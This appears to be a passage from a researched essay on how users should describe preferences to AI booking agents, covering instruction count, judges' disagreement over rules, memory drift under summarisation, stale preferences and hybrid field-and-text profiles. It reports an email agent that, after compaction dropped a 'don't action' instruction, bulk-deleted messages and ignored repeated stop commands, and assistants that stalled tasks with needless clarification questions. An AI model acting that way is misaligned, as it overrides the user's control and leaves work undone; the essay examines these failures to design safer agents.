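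The evidence that newer models are less sensitive to format is weaker. Eliav cites work from 2024 in which trivial changes to spacing and punctuation shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. He also cites work from that year in which format affected stronger models less. The differences in his own experiment were mostly far smaller than 76 points, but he used different tasks, and the Gemini result shows that a recent model can still fail badly on one format.

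Format can also matter when the text is very long. Eliav asked the models to find facts in an invented encyclopedia. Up to about 64,000 tokens, or pieces of words, they found almost all the facts in every format. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain text and between 82% and 87% in the other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text at 512,000. A profile of Ana would be much shorter than these texts, but her email might be as long.

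These experiments used rules and facts rather than accounts of what someone values, but their results are consistent with the small loss that Park and colleagues found when they turned interviews into bullet points. When a capable model reads a short profile, changing only the layout probably prevents few misreadings.

### What happens as instructions multiply

The number of instructions has a much larger effect than their format. The table shows how often each model in Eliav's experiment obeyed every rule at once:

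| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some decline is unavoidable even if each rule is as easy to follow as before. If a model has a 95% chance of obeying any one rule, and the chances are independent, it will obey all of *n* rules with probability

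0.95ⁿ

which is 60% for 10 rules, 36% for 20, 13% for 40 and 2% for 80. Qwen 27B comes close to this. Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't. Its 94% with 10 rules implies a chance of over 99% for each one, so it should have obeyed all 40 about 77% of the time, and it managed 24%. The extra rules were mostly simple ones about single words, so the most likely explanation is that the rules made one another harder to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found that models usually follow single instructions but fail increasingly often to follow all of them together, partly because some instructions become harder as others are added.

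Newer and larger models do better when the instructions apply to different parts of the work. *LIFT* (2026) tested documents in which each section had its own constraints. When the number per section stayed the same, adding constraints elsewhere in the document hardly affected the leading models, but smaller models kept getting worse. Eliav's models didn't have this advantage because every rule applied to the same short essay. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt also helped, often bringing compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

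These models can easily handle Ana's three sentences and four fields. But an assistant that keeps adding notes about her could have 40 within a year, and the model would then have to divide its attention between a note about window seats and the one about her father. When booking a train, the agent should read only the notes relevant to trains.

### Readers who disagree about the same principle

Counting how many rules a model obeys works only if the judges agree on what counts as obeying. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude, a list of principles for the model to follow. Five open-weight models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more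 than half of the conversations. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

The models often differed over how broadly to read a rule. "Minimize harm", for example, could cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. All five models leaned towards broad readings, though the degree varied by model and rule. Disagreement generally fell when He and colleagues told every model to use the same method of interpretation, such as sticking closely to the text. Some of the disagreement may come from the study's own wording, because the study took rules written for choosing the better of two replies and adapted them into rules that a single reply had to meet.

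AI models can interpret even a detailed document differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's full specification of how its models should behave and asked whether each of 5,000 replies complied with it. Any two models agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the reply because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less factual. In another case, about bank loans, Claude was the lenient one. The requests were designed to set one value against another, so agreement on everyday questions would probably be higher.

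A model can also disagree with itself. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models decide which of two replies a written principle favoured. Two different models agreed 73% of the time and a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A model therefore disagreed with itself more than two-thirds as often as it disagreed with another model. This counts against the worry that agents built on one model would all read "treated decently" the same way, although they could still share a tendency.

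Clifford and colleagues also kept the principles the same and compared two ways of combining them. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a reply. In the other, each principle got one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on 73% of choices. Rewriting the principles using cases where they had failed raised agreement to 78%, but made the language model only about one point better at predicting what people preferred. Ana's paragraph likewise leaves the agent to decide how much each of her concerns counts.

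Disagreement can be useful as a warning. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure how ambiguous a rule is by asking a range of readers to apply it to particular cases. In simplified form, the score for one case is

4*x*(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the share of readers who think the rule allows it. The score is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly, and the rule's overall score is the average over the cases. Suppose ten readers apply Ana's "Never make me miss Friday dinner". All ten allow a train that arrives at 16:00, five allow the one at 17:55, and nine allow a late train on a Friday when her father is away. The three scores are 0, 1 and 0.36, so the rule scores 0.45.

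Her sentence sounds decisive, and a simpler test can miss the ambiguity in such wording. When Dong and colleagues wrote rules that sounded clear but divided readers, asking a language model to rate their ambiguity directly didn't work, but the method based on cases did. With simulated readers, the scores also matched disagreement among real people fairly well, though only in one subject area, university rules on speech. The measure can't detect a misreading that all the readers share. If all ten think "people" means passengers, the score is 0 even though they are all wrong.

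### Which errors are easy to see

A program can check whether a ticket costs more than 150 or whether a journey overlaps with a blocked evening. It can also check some free-text instructions. If an agent has the full list of flights, software can check whether the agent recommended the cheapest, so the Gemini error would be easy to catch. Ana's agent, though, can't calculate whether cleaners are treated decently. A program can check an instruction only if someone can turn it into a calculation, which is more often possible with fields than with free text.

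Ji and colleagues used programs to check formats, required fields and lengths, and a language model to judge meaning, quality and whether the reply followed the preference. Even with fixed criteria, about 6% of the outcomes with a profile remained unresolved. The disagreements over OpenAI's specification suggest that the judge may also be wrong when it is confident. *LIFT* found that in weaker models, adding constraints that need a judge lowered scores more than adding constraints that a program can verify. In those models, misread sentences may therefore be more common than misread fields as well as harder to detect, unless the judge's own errors contributed to the lower scores.

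Asking an agent how it interpreted a user's information isn't a reliable check. In experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues, models that gave rich users more expensive flights rarely mentioned weighing anything against price. In *The Personalization Mirage*, models had some success rating which of their own claims about a user lacked support, scoring between 0.58 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

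Some misreadings show up only when an agent's replies are compared with and without a piece of personal information. If an agent that knows about Ana's savings picks an expensive ticket, she can't tell from that one choice whether her savings were the reason. A tester can repeat the request without her financial details and see whether the price falls. Ji and colleagues also compared replies with and without a profile, and found a loss of quality that their success rates did not show.

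Programs can also fail, because they check the field and not the reason for it. Software that enforces Ana's Friday block will approve the train that arrives at 17:55 without recording an error. A language model given her sentence about dinner, and the fact that the station is an hour from her father's house, would be more likely to catch the problem.

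## Keeping the description current and in force

An agent that reads Ana's paragraph correctly when she writes it can still book the wrong train a year later. Ana's life may change, as when her father joins the choir and dinner moves to Thursday. The stored record may change even though she hasn't, for example if software that tidies her profile shortens "I'd rather take the train, but not when my son is with me" to "prefers trains". Or the agent may stop applying a record that is still accurate, because months of conversation have followed it. Asking Ana to review her profile would help with the first two problems, but not the third.

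### Asking people whether their old text still holds

To see whether people's preferences had changed, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning PRISM participants what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave. 488 of them (92.0%) agreed or strongly agreed that the answer still represented their preferences. In the meantime, the share who used a language model every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, so the statements seem to have remained representative despite a lot of new experience.

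The researchers then asked everyone to edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 people (46.8%) changed something. Only 42 people had not agreed that their old statement still represented them, so at least 206 of those who edited it had agreed. The edits averaged 121 characters, counting every character added, deleted or replaced. Some only corrected spelling, but others added an exception to a rule, dropped a rule or limited it to certain situations. Even a short edit can matter a great deal, as with Ana's 30-character "but not when my son is with me".

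Asking people whether they still agree with their old statement is a weak test, partly because the statement suggests the answer, as a list of options does in a survey. Someone who asked for honesty and politeness in 2023 is unlikely to reject them in 2025. The question also draws attention away from what the statement leaves out, and it doesn't test whether the statement predicts choices. In the same experiment, people chose a model with a profile less often than the ordinary one.

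Ana could pass this test even if her paragraph were outdated. If she reread "Never make me miss Friday dinner with my father" in April, she might agree at once because she still cares about the dinner, and not notice that the day is out of date. A stronger test would have her write the paragraph again without seeing the old one, then compare how well each version predicts her recent bookings.

### How often patients change their minds

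Studies of treatment preferences show how much the method of asking matters:

| Study | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch holders of advance directives | Whether a life event had changed their views | 97% to 98% said no |
| Frail older people | To rate six general goals, up to three times in 24 weeks | Ratings stable for 61% to 86%, depending on the goal |
| Review of 25 studies of seriously ill patients | Their goals or treatment preferences, two to seven times | At least half of patients changed in 10 studies |

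The Dutch figures come from *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which is based on questionnaires sent every 18 months for six years. Like Kirk's participants, respondents judged for themselves whether their views had changed. In each round, 1.2% to 1.6% of the members of a right-to-die association who had been through a life event said their views had changed, yet 6.3% to 10.1% had altered their directive or made a new one. Some of these changes, such as naming a different surrogate, may have had nothing to do with their views. People who join such an association probably have unusually firm opinions.

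Researchers find much more change in studies where people state their preferences afresh each time. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed their preferences at least once was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. The length of the follow-up made no detectable difference.

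Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic, but inconsistent answering would produce the same pattern. Suppose each patient has a 15% chance of giving a different answer, for no particular reason, every time researchers repeat a question. After one repetition, 15% of patients will have changed their answer. After six, 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%, will have changed it at least once. Noise can't explain all the changes, though, because several studies found that they were associated with patients' health, emotional state or understanding of their prognosis.

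Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between general statements of values and lists of treatments. Among general goals, stability varied a lot. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, the study of frail older people, ratings of the importance of being comfortable stayed stable for 86% of participants and ratings of extending life for only 61%. But more than 80% of participants rated comfort as important every time, so those ratings had little room to change, while opinion on extending life was divided. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, found only four studies of general goals. So there is no good evidence that Ana's paragraph will stay true for longer than her form.

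### Whether an earlier statement binds a changed person

When a person changes, someone must decide whether their earlier statement still counts. The best-known dispute about this concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She could no longer keep her place in a novel, but she was one of the happiest people he knew. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she became demented. Dworkin thinks that if she then developed pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, her autonomy would require others to respect the document. Rebecca Dresser, who works on law and medical ethics, disputes almost every step of his argument in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995).

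Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels from moment to moment, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life is good by one's own standards. Margo's pleasure in her day is an experiential interest, while her earlier wish not to end her life in dementia is a critical one. Dresser replies that many people take life as it comes, without a plan for the whole of it, so a policy based on critical interests would suit only some of them.

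Dworkin then assumes that people keep their critical interests after losing the ability to think about them, and therefore that Margo still has hers. Dresser doubts that this is obvious, because if the patient shares hardly any memories or character traits with the woman who signed, it is unclear why that woman should decide for her.

Dworkin's next premise is that the purpose of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to their own character, even when they choose badly. A competent decision therefore stays in force until the person competently withdraws it, which Margo can no longer do. Dresser objects that people who sign such documents know little about living with dementia, and can't revise their decision if dementia turns out to be more bearable than they feared.

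Dworkin argues that following the document is also best for Margo, because her critical interests matter more than her pleasures. Dresser instead gives priority to the patient who exists now and would benefit from the antibiotics. Dworkin allows that people might have other reasons to save someone who plainly enjoys her life, even though this would violate her autonomy.

Murali's review gives some support to Dresser's point about information, since in three studies patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their minds. But this counts less against a directive from someone who has nursed a parent through dementia. The doubt about whether the patient is still Margo has an awkward consequence, because if she were not, she would also have no claim to Margo's savings. The disagreement about whose interests come first is the hardest to settle, and no study of how stable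 patients' preferences are could settle it.

Ana is competent, so on either view her latest decision overrides her old paragraph. Dworkin's argument would not support an agent that refused to book a Friday evening train because of something she wrote in March.

### What repeated rewriting does to a profile

Many assistants don't keep a person's exact words. A language model extracts notes from a conversation and later merges them with newer notes. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the software may replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. The next summary then condenses the previous one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 50 interactions a day, whose first week will have been summarised at least three times. The result tends to be a generic version that fails on unusual cases.

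Rewriting can also make a preference stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference could grow stronger with each summary until the agent acts against what the user wanted. For Ana, "I'd rather take the train" might become "prefers trains", then "always travels by train".

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured errors of this kind in notes that language models had written about long conversations. Of the 391 notes they could classify, 78 (20%) contained a claim that the conversations didn't support. In one case, a woman hoped to found a sports academy and had supportive friends. According to the note, she was already building the academy with their help.

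They also followed notes through repeated rewriting. The table shows how many had changed when something happened, or whether it was planned, uncertain or done:

| What had changed | Model | First note | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Timing | Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Certainty | Gemma | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Certainty | Qwen | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the set of notes and the writing settings also differed between rounds. Both models were also fairly small. Still, the increases are very large, and an agent that reads "might move to Lyon" as "has moved to Lyon" will book trains from the wrong station.

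Having another model check each note before saving it did not reliably keep out unsupported notes. Depending on the model and the method, the checkers accepted between 59% and 90% of them. When Liu and Zhao made the check stricter by asking Gemma to verify four additional details, all true, the share of valid notes it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

Stronger models have similar trouble when they rewrite notes on how to solve problems. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. It kept solving every puzzle when it wrote its notes from all the solutions together, so the piecemeal updating caused the decline. Keeping the original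 records worked about as well as the rewriting methods the researchers tested, and sometimes better.

Puzzles differ from preferences, but one of the causes also applies to Ana. As the model generalised its notes, it dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. "But not when my son is with me" is such a condition. A profile writer could reduce the risk by starting each update from Ana's original statements instead of its last summary, but it would then have to process all of them again.

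Summarising can also help. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, compared Mem0, a tool that builds notes across conversations, with a search for the five most relevant exchanges. On a five-point scale for how well replies took account of the user's preference, the two were about equal when the user had stated the preference directly (4.48 and 4.45). When the preference emerged only from experiences mentioned in several conversations, Mem0 scored 4.29 and the search 3.70. Notes can combine hints scattered across exchanges, but they add less when Ana has already written something down in full.

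### Fields that keep their wording and go stale

Updating a field avoids most of this damage. If Ana changes her maximum price, the software replaces one number and leaves the Friday block unchanged, however many times she edits the rest of the form. But the block will also stay the same after the choir begins. Software can't distinguish a value Ana confirmed yesterday from one she entered three years ago unless it also stores a date. Overwriting the day with "Thursday" would erase the record that it was once Friday, and that record would be useful if the choir stopped for the summer.

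An agent can do worse with stale information than with none. In a study that Bronsdon (2026) cites in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, an agent whose memory kept every old fact scored 0.21 after the facts had reversed, while one with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that kept only the latest version of each fact also scored 0.21, so overwriting old facts was not enough to fix this.

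How an agent looks up a preference also matters. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested whether assistants still used short-term preferences that had expired. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a text memory, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0 and searched for relevant facts. These systems differed in more than their format, but the result shows the danger of searching only by topic. A search for "dinner with father" would find the Friday block because it is relevant, even if it is no longer true.

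The agent may make such an error because it never found the new preference, or because it found it and used the old one anyway. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests for reliance on old preferences by including the outdated choice among the possible answers and linking each change to a recorded event in the user's life. A tester could do the same for Ana by telling the agent about the choir, then offering it one train that clashes with Thursday dinner and another that clashes with the old Friday dinner.

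### When the agent stops applying a preference

A preference can also be current and correctly stored yet have no effect. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 preferences, each expressed in three ways. For example, a user might say "I don't like jazz" and later ask what to do in New Orleans, where an ordinary answer would recommend jazz clubs. The researchers put up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, and a language model judged whether the answer respected the preference.

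After only ten exchanges, most models did so less than 10% of the time. The table shows results for restaurant recommendations, with and without a sentence just before the answer that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences:

| Model | 10 exchanges | With reminder | 300 exchanges | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
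| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so Gemini's rise from 7% to 91% means it could still find the preference after ten exchanges but hadn't used it. After 300 exchanges, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests they could no longer find the preference. Searching the conversation for relevant passages and placing them next to the question worked best for most of the models Zhao and colleagues tested.

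These models date from 2024. Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise in March 2026 and have since added newer models. They invented 100 users with 1,300 preferences, some explicit and some implied, and placed the preferences in histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored lower with every increase in length. Some weaker models showed no clear decline, perhaps because they rarely used the preferences even in short histories.

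Even with the total length fixed at 142,000 tokens, GPT-5 did worse when most of the unrelated conversation came after the user's last mention of a preference. This is a reason to insert Ana's profile just before each booking request. At 142,000 tokens, a reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as a search did, and added only about 35 tokens to the input instead of about 1,200. At 247,000 tokens, the search worked best.

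Both tests concern things a user mentions once in conversation. Ana's paragraph is in her assistant's settings, which should make it easier to find, but the PrefEval results suggest that the agent may find it and still need a prompt to use it.

### An instruction lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how her agent, OpenClaw, lost a standing instruction. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the resulting summary left out the instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. It ignored several messages telling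 it to stop, so she ran to her computer to stop it.

Yue made this diagnosis herself and was not certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and that she told a questioner she might have missed one. In either case, the rule existed only as text that the model had to retain and follow. If the email tool had blocked every deletion she had not approved, a bad summary could not have removed that protection.

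The case also shows a weakness of short trials. The test inbox never grew large enough to trigger compaction, so weeks of correct behaviour there was weak evidence of how the agent would handle the real inbox. The ten trial bookings for Ana would have the same weakness, so the agent should repeat a few of them at the end of a long conversation.

### Remedies and their costs

Dating each entry takes little work. Ana's agent could store when she said something and, if she mentioned it, how long it would hold. A date doesn't show whether the entry is still true, but it lets the agent prefer newer statements and question old ones. *TransMem* (2026) also stores each change as a separate record, such as "dinner moved from Friday to Thursday in March". This record shows that the Friday entry is out of date and what replaced it. However, a language model has to detect the changes, so the stored history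 will lack any it misses and include any it invents.

Expiry removes stale entries without anyone having to notice them, but it also removes good ones. Of 1,554 histories of user interests in *PersonaMem-v3*, 77% showed people returning to the same interest and only 13% showed it fading. A short expiry date for everything would discard many preferences that people still have. Losing a good entry can do as much harm as keeping a false one. When Liu and Zhao removed a note that a question depended on, wrong answers rose by 93 to 100 percentage points, slightly more than when they supplied a distorted note. Expiry suits plans with an end date, such as a trip. When a hard constraint like the family dinner reaches its date, the agent should ask whether it still applies and keep it in force in the meantime.

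Reviewing the description after a relevant event takes less of Ana's time than reviewing it monthly. Medical research offers some guidance on which events matter. The Dutch directive holders were more likely to alter their documents after the death of someone close, and hospital stays and changes in health were associated with changed preferences in some of the studies Murali reviewed. For Ana, a new job or a child leaving home might be a good occasion. But the agent has to learn about the event, which may mean reading her calendar or email. It should also ask something specific. A question like "You've seen your father on the last three Thursdays. Has the dinner moved?" is harder to answer without thinking than a request to confirm her profile.

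Keeping Ana's original words beside any summary lets her or the agent check what the summary changed. Storing them costs little, but reading them takes time and tokens, and a complete archive exposes more private information if someone gains access to it. The surrounding conversation is also worth keeping, because it may support a note when the cited passage doesn't. In Liu and Zhao's two collections, 43% and 51% of notes lacked sufficient support in the passages they cited, but a wider search of the conversations found sufficient support for about 60% of those notes.

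*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes an automatic check that converts the current memory and the original record into vectors and measures the distance between them. The check takes little compute, but it could miss a small change that reverses the meaning. The film recommenders that treated "does not want to see horror" as similar to horror used the same kind of vectors.

An archive also has to remain readable. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a story of more than 6,000 messages written with Claude, which the app compacted at least six times. After the early compactions, the app gave the model the location of a file with the full conversation. By the end of September the older part of that file was gone, and when the model tried to look up the text in the chat itself, it reported finding only "content redacted". The user had to retell the important events from memory.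 Ana can keep her own dated copy of the paragraph, which is less than a page long, instead of depending on such a file.

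## Combining text and fields, and testing the result

A profile can combine limits that software enforces with reasons that a language model interprets, as long as Ana decides beforehand what happens when the two conflict.

### A division of labour

After a few questions from her agent, Ana's profile could look like this:

| Part | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Fields | Up to 150 without asking, never above 180; at her father's house by 18:00 on Fridays |
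| Permissions | Fields | May book tickets and read her calendar; may not open her bank statements |
| Exclusions | Fields | No overnight coaches |
| Reasons | Text | "I don't mind paying more so that cleaners and train crews are treated decently." |
| Exceptions | Text | "I'd rather take the train, but not when my son is with me. He gets restless after two hours." |
| Priorities | Text | "Dinner with my father comes first, then my son's comfort, then how staff are treated." |

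Limits belong in fields because a booking tool can enforce them even if a summary drops the text, as seems to have happened to Summer Yue's instruction. But software applies fields literally. Ana's two price levels let the agent ask about a ticket at 160, and her Friday limit now specifies where she has to be instead of blocking out hours.

The case for putting permissions in fields is even stronger, because an agent can't misuse information it never sees, such as the financial field that Priyanshu and colleagues blocked. If Ana wrote that the agent should ignore her savings, it would still see them. Exclusions also belong in fields, partly because some recommenders responded to "no electronic music" with more electronic music. A filter removes overnight coaches before any model compares them with Ana's profile.

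Reasons have to be text because they are mainly useful in cases that nobody foresaw, such as the replacement coach. Exceptions can be text or fields, but text is less secure because a model may overlook a sentence. For Ana's son, a mistake would mean a miserable afternoon, which she can probably accept. If he had a severe allergy, she should want a field for it. The choice depends on how bad a single failure would be and whether a program could detect it.

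Ana knows that dinner comes before price, but she doesn't know her weights, and software would apply an invented number to every ticket. The argument for also putting her priorities in fields, as weights, is that unlike a language model, a formula gives the same answer every time, but those weights can be added later, based on her bookings.

### A rule for conflicts and a list of questions

Ana's profile also needs a short written rule:

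> My fields always apply. My text can add restrictions but can't remove any. What I ask for today overrides my text. An exception overrides the preference it limits.

The rule favours fields over text because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If the agent misreads a sentence as a restriction, Ana misses a good ticket. If it misreads one as a permission, it spends her money. The objection is that an outdated field will keep blocking things she now wants, and the rule can't prevent that. It needs a list of cases in which the agent must ask her:

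- The best ticket costs between 150 and 180.
- No ticket satisfies every field.
- The text and the fields disagree.
- The choice depends on a fact the agent can't find, such as how a new operator treats its staff.

In each case, the agent should ask only if different answers would lead to different bookings. Unnecessary questions can keep it from finishing the task. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that look up stored preferences while helping simulated users with mathematics and programming. In one recurring failure, the assistant found many conflicting preferences and asked for clarification instead of solving the problem. With ordinary retrieval, 44.3% of sessions ran out of turns, compared with 26.4% when the system also learned from users' reactions which preferences to retrieve.

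The simulated users have an average of 43 preferences each. Every preference has a condition and an action, such as "I give a clear and specific instruction" and "execute directly without asking for confirmation". Another preference is to confirm the plan before starting a complex task. These two conflict, so they are coded with the same conflict group, "autonomy". Each also has a list of cue words that indicate when it takes priority, such as "do this" for the first and "project" for the second.

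These codes show that two preferences can conflict, but not always which one takes priority. "Do this project" contains a cue for both preferences, and the published profile doesn't rank them. Ana's written rule has the same weakness if two of her exceptions conflict, so the list of questions has to come with it.

Hao and colleagues also report that their assistant, a small Llama model, often treated coded rules as background data and followed prose summaries more readily. This may not apply to Ana's agent, because the test's instructions were designed for prose notes and current models are much stronger. Still, the software could easily store her limits as fields for the booking tool and show them to the model as sentences.

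### Three bookings

On a Tuesday in February, Ana has to go to Lyon alone. There is a flight for 85, a train for 90 from an operator that treats its cleaners badly, and a train for 130 from one that treats them well. All three satisfy the fields, so the agent chooses using the text. Ana wrote that she prefers trains and will pay more if staff are treated decently. The 130 fare is below the price at which the agent has to ask her, so it books that train.

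In summer she travels with her son, and the agent has to choose between a six-hour train for 95 and a flight for 140. The hybrid profile has no "mode = train" field to override her exception, so the agent books the flight. A 90-minute train would have been a harder case, because the exception as worded rules it out but the reason she gave for it doesn't. The agent should then ask her.

The third booking is in April, after her father has joined the choir and dinner has moved to Thursday. Ana has added "Dinner is on Thursdays now" to her text but forgotten to update the field. She wants to spend one night with a friend in Lyon, leaving at 16:00 and coming back the next morning. The return ticket costs 95 if she leaves on Thursday, 110 on Friday and 120 on Saturday. Her text rules out Thursday, but her field still rules out Friday.

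Under her rule, both restrictions apply for now. The agent asks, "You wrote that dinner is on Thursday, but the form still blocks Friday. Should I move the block to Thursday?" Ana confirms, the software changes the field, and the agent books the Friday trip. If she doesn't reply before the tickets sell out, the agent books the Saturday trip, which costs her 10 more but breaks neither restriction.

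An agent that used only the fields would have booked Thursday and made her miss dinner. An agent that always preferred the text would have chosen correctly here, but it would also override the limit of 180 if it misread "I don't mind paying more."

### Translating in both directions

If Ana doesn't want to fill in a form, a model could fill it in from her paragraph. A second model could then turn the completed fields back into sentences, and Ana could correct whatever is wrong. The second model mustn't see her paragraph, because it could copy the exception about her son from there and hide that the exception is missing from the fields.

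Her train preference might go through three rounds:

| Fields | Back in words | Ana's correction |
|---|---|---|
| mode = train | "You prefer the train on every trip." | "Not with my son." |
| son travelling: trains excluded | "I will never book a train when your son is with you." | "Short ones are fine." |
| son travelling and over two hours: plane over train; otherwise: train over plane | "You prefer the train, except for journeys of more than two hours with your son." | None |

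The model made the first error by dropping a condition. Ana's wording is partly responsible for the second, since "not when my son is with me" could be a preference or a ban. She might have reread her sentence many times without noticing the ambiguity, because she knew what she meant, but the blunt "never" makes it obvious.

A vague phrase can still be vague after the round trip. The model may turn Ana's sentence about decent treatment into "treatment of people = important", and the second model may turn that into "It matters to you that people are treated decently". Ana could approve this even if the agent interprets "people" as passengers, just as the Germans missed mistakes in their own directives. Each sentence should therefore come with a decision that follows from it. If the agent adds "so I would book you into first class", Ana will see the mistake.

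The first model can also add preferences that Ana never expressed. Hao and colleagues trained a small model to turn conversations into conditions and actions. It found 97.5% of the preferences that a larger model had labelled, but only 37.7% of what it extracted matched those labels. Their system filters out irrelevant entries later. If Ana had to approve the extracted preferences on a form, she might have to delete more than half the rows.

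### Learning a weight for each sentence

Ana's order of priorities doesn't indicate how much more she would pay for decent treatment. Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, add such numbers to a text profile for news and books. The profile is a list of interests in plain language, such as "investigative journalism about corporate governance", and software gives each one a weight. An article's score is

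score = Σ *w*ₖ *s*ₖ

where *s*ₖ is how similar the article is to the *k*th interest and *w*ₖ is that interest's weight. To find the weights, the software takes the articles a person has seen in the past and marks each as 1 if they clicked on it and 0 if they didn't. It then uses least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, to make the scores match these marks as closely as possible. Counting clicks would be simpler, but a site that showed someone hundreds of football stories would collect some football clicks even from a person who usually ignored them.

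On news, the full system ranked a clicked article above a skipped one 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the best rival recommender and 50% for guessing. Without learned weights, it never did better than about 60%, so the weights matter a lot here, at least for lists of 20 or more interests like the published example.

People can still edit the sentences. When the researchers added an interest in a topic to users' profiles, 88% of those users received recommendations on it. When they deleted a topic from users' profiles, 15% of those users still received recommendations on it, usually because another interest overlapped with it.

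The system can't represent things a person wants to avoid, so it couldn't account for Ana's wish to avoid overnight coaches. Li and colleagues suggest filtering the results afterwards, which is what an exclusion field does. A single weight for "travelling by train" fails for the same reason that no weights fitted Ana's form.

Ana's agent could use the method more modestly. After a year of bookings, it could estimate how much she has paid for decent treatment and show her the result as a sentence, such as "You seem to accept about 25 more". With only 20 bookings the estimate would be rough, and she should be able to correct it.

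### P3P and APPEL

Web designers tried to automate a similar decision with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which became an official standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in April 2002. A website would publish a coded description of what it did with visitors' data, choosing from 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five retention periods. A visitor's browser could then compare that description with the visitor's preferences.

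*A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)* (Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori, 2002) proposed a language for those preferences. An APPEL file is a list of rules that the browser checks in order. The first rule that matches determines whether the browser requests the page normally, sends only limited information or blocks the page. A rule can also make the browser ask the user.

Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2003), in *An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P*, show how hard it was to write a correct rule. Their imaginary user, Jack, accepts only two purposes for data use: completing the current transaction and analysis under a pseudonym. His rule is meant to accept only sites that limit themselves to these purposes, but it fires if any one statement in a site's policy matches. It therefore accepts a site that uses some data for the transaction and other data for telemarketing.

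Jack's second version blocks many acceptable sites. In the third, he lists the ten purposes he rejects, but a site gets past the list by defining a new purpose, "telemarketing-home". To allow personal recommendations as long as the site doesn't share the data, he needs two rules and an even longer list. His condition about sharing is the same kind as "but not when my son is with me".

Agrawal and colleagues were promoting a rival language, so they had a reason to look for faults. But they found several mistakes in the simple example in APPEL's own specification. The specification recommends putting the rules that accept sites first, but Agrawal and colleagues show that the rules that block sites generally have to come first. If a language's designers can get its conflict rule wrong, Ana should test hers on some cases before she trusts it.

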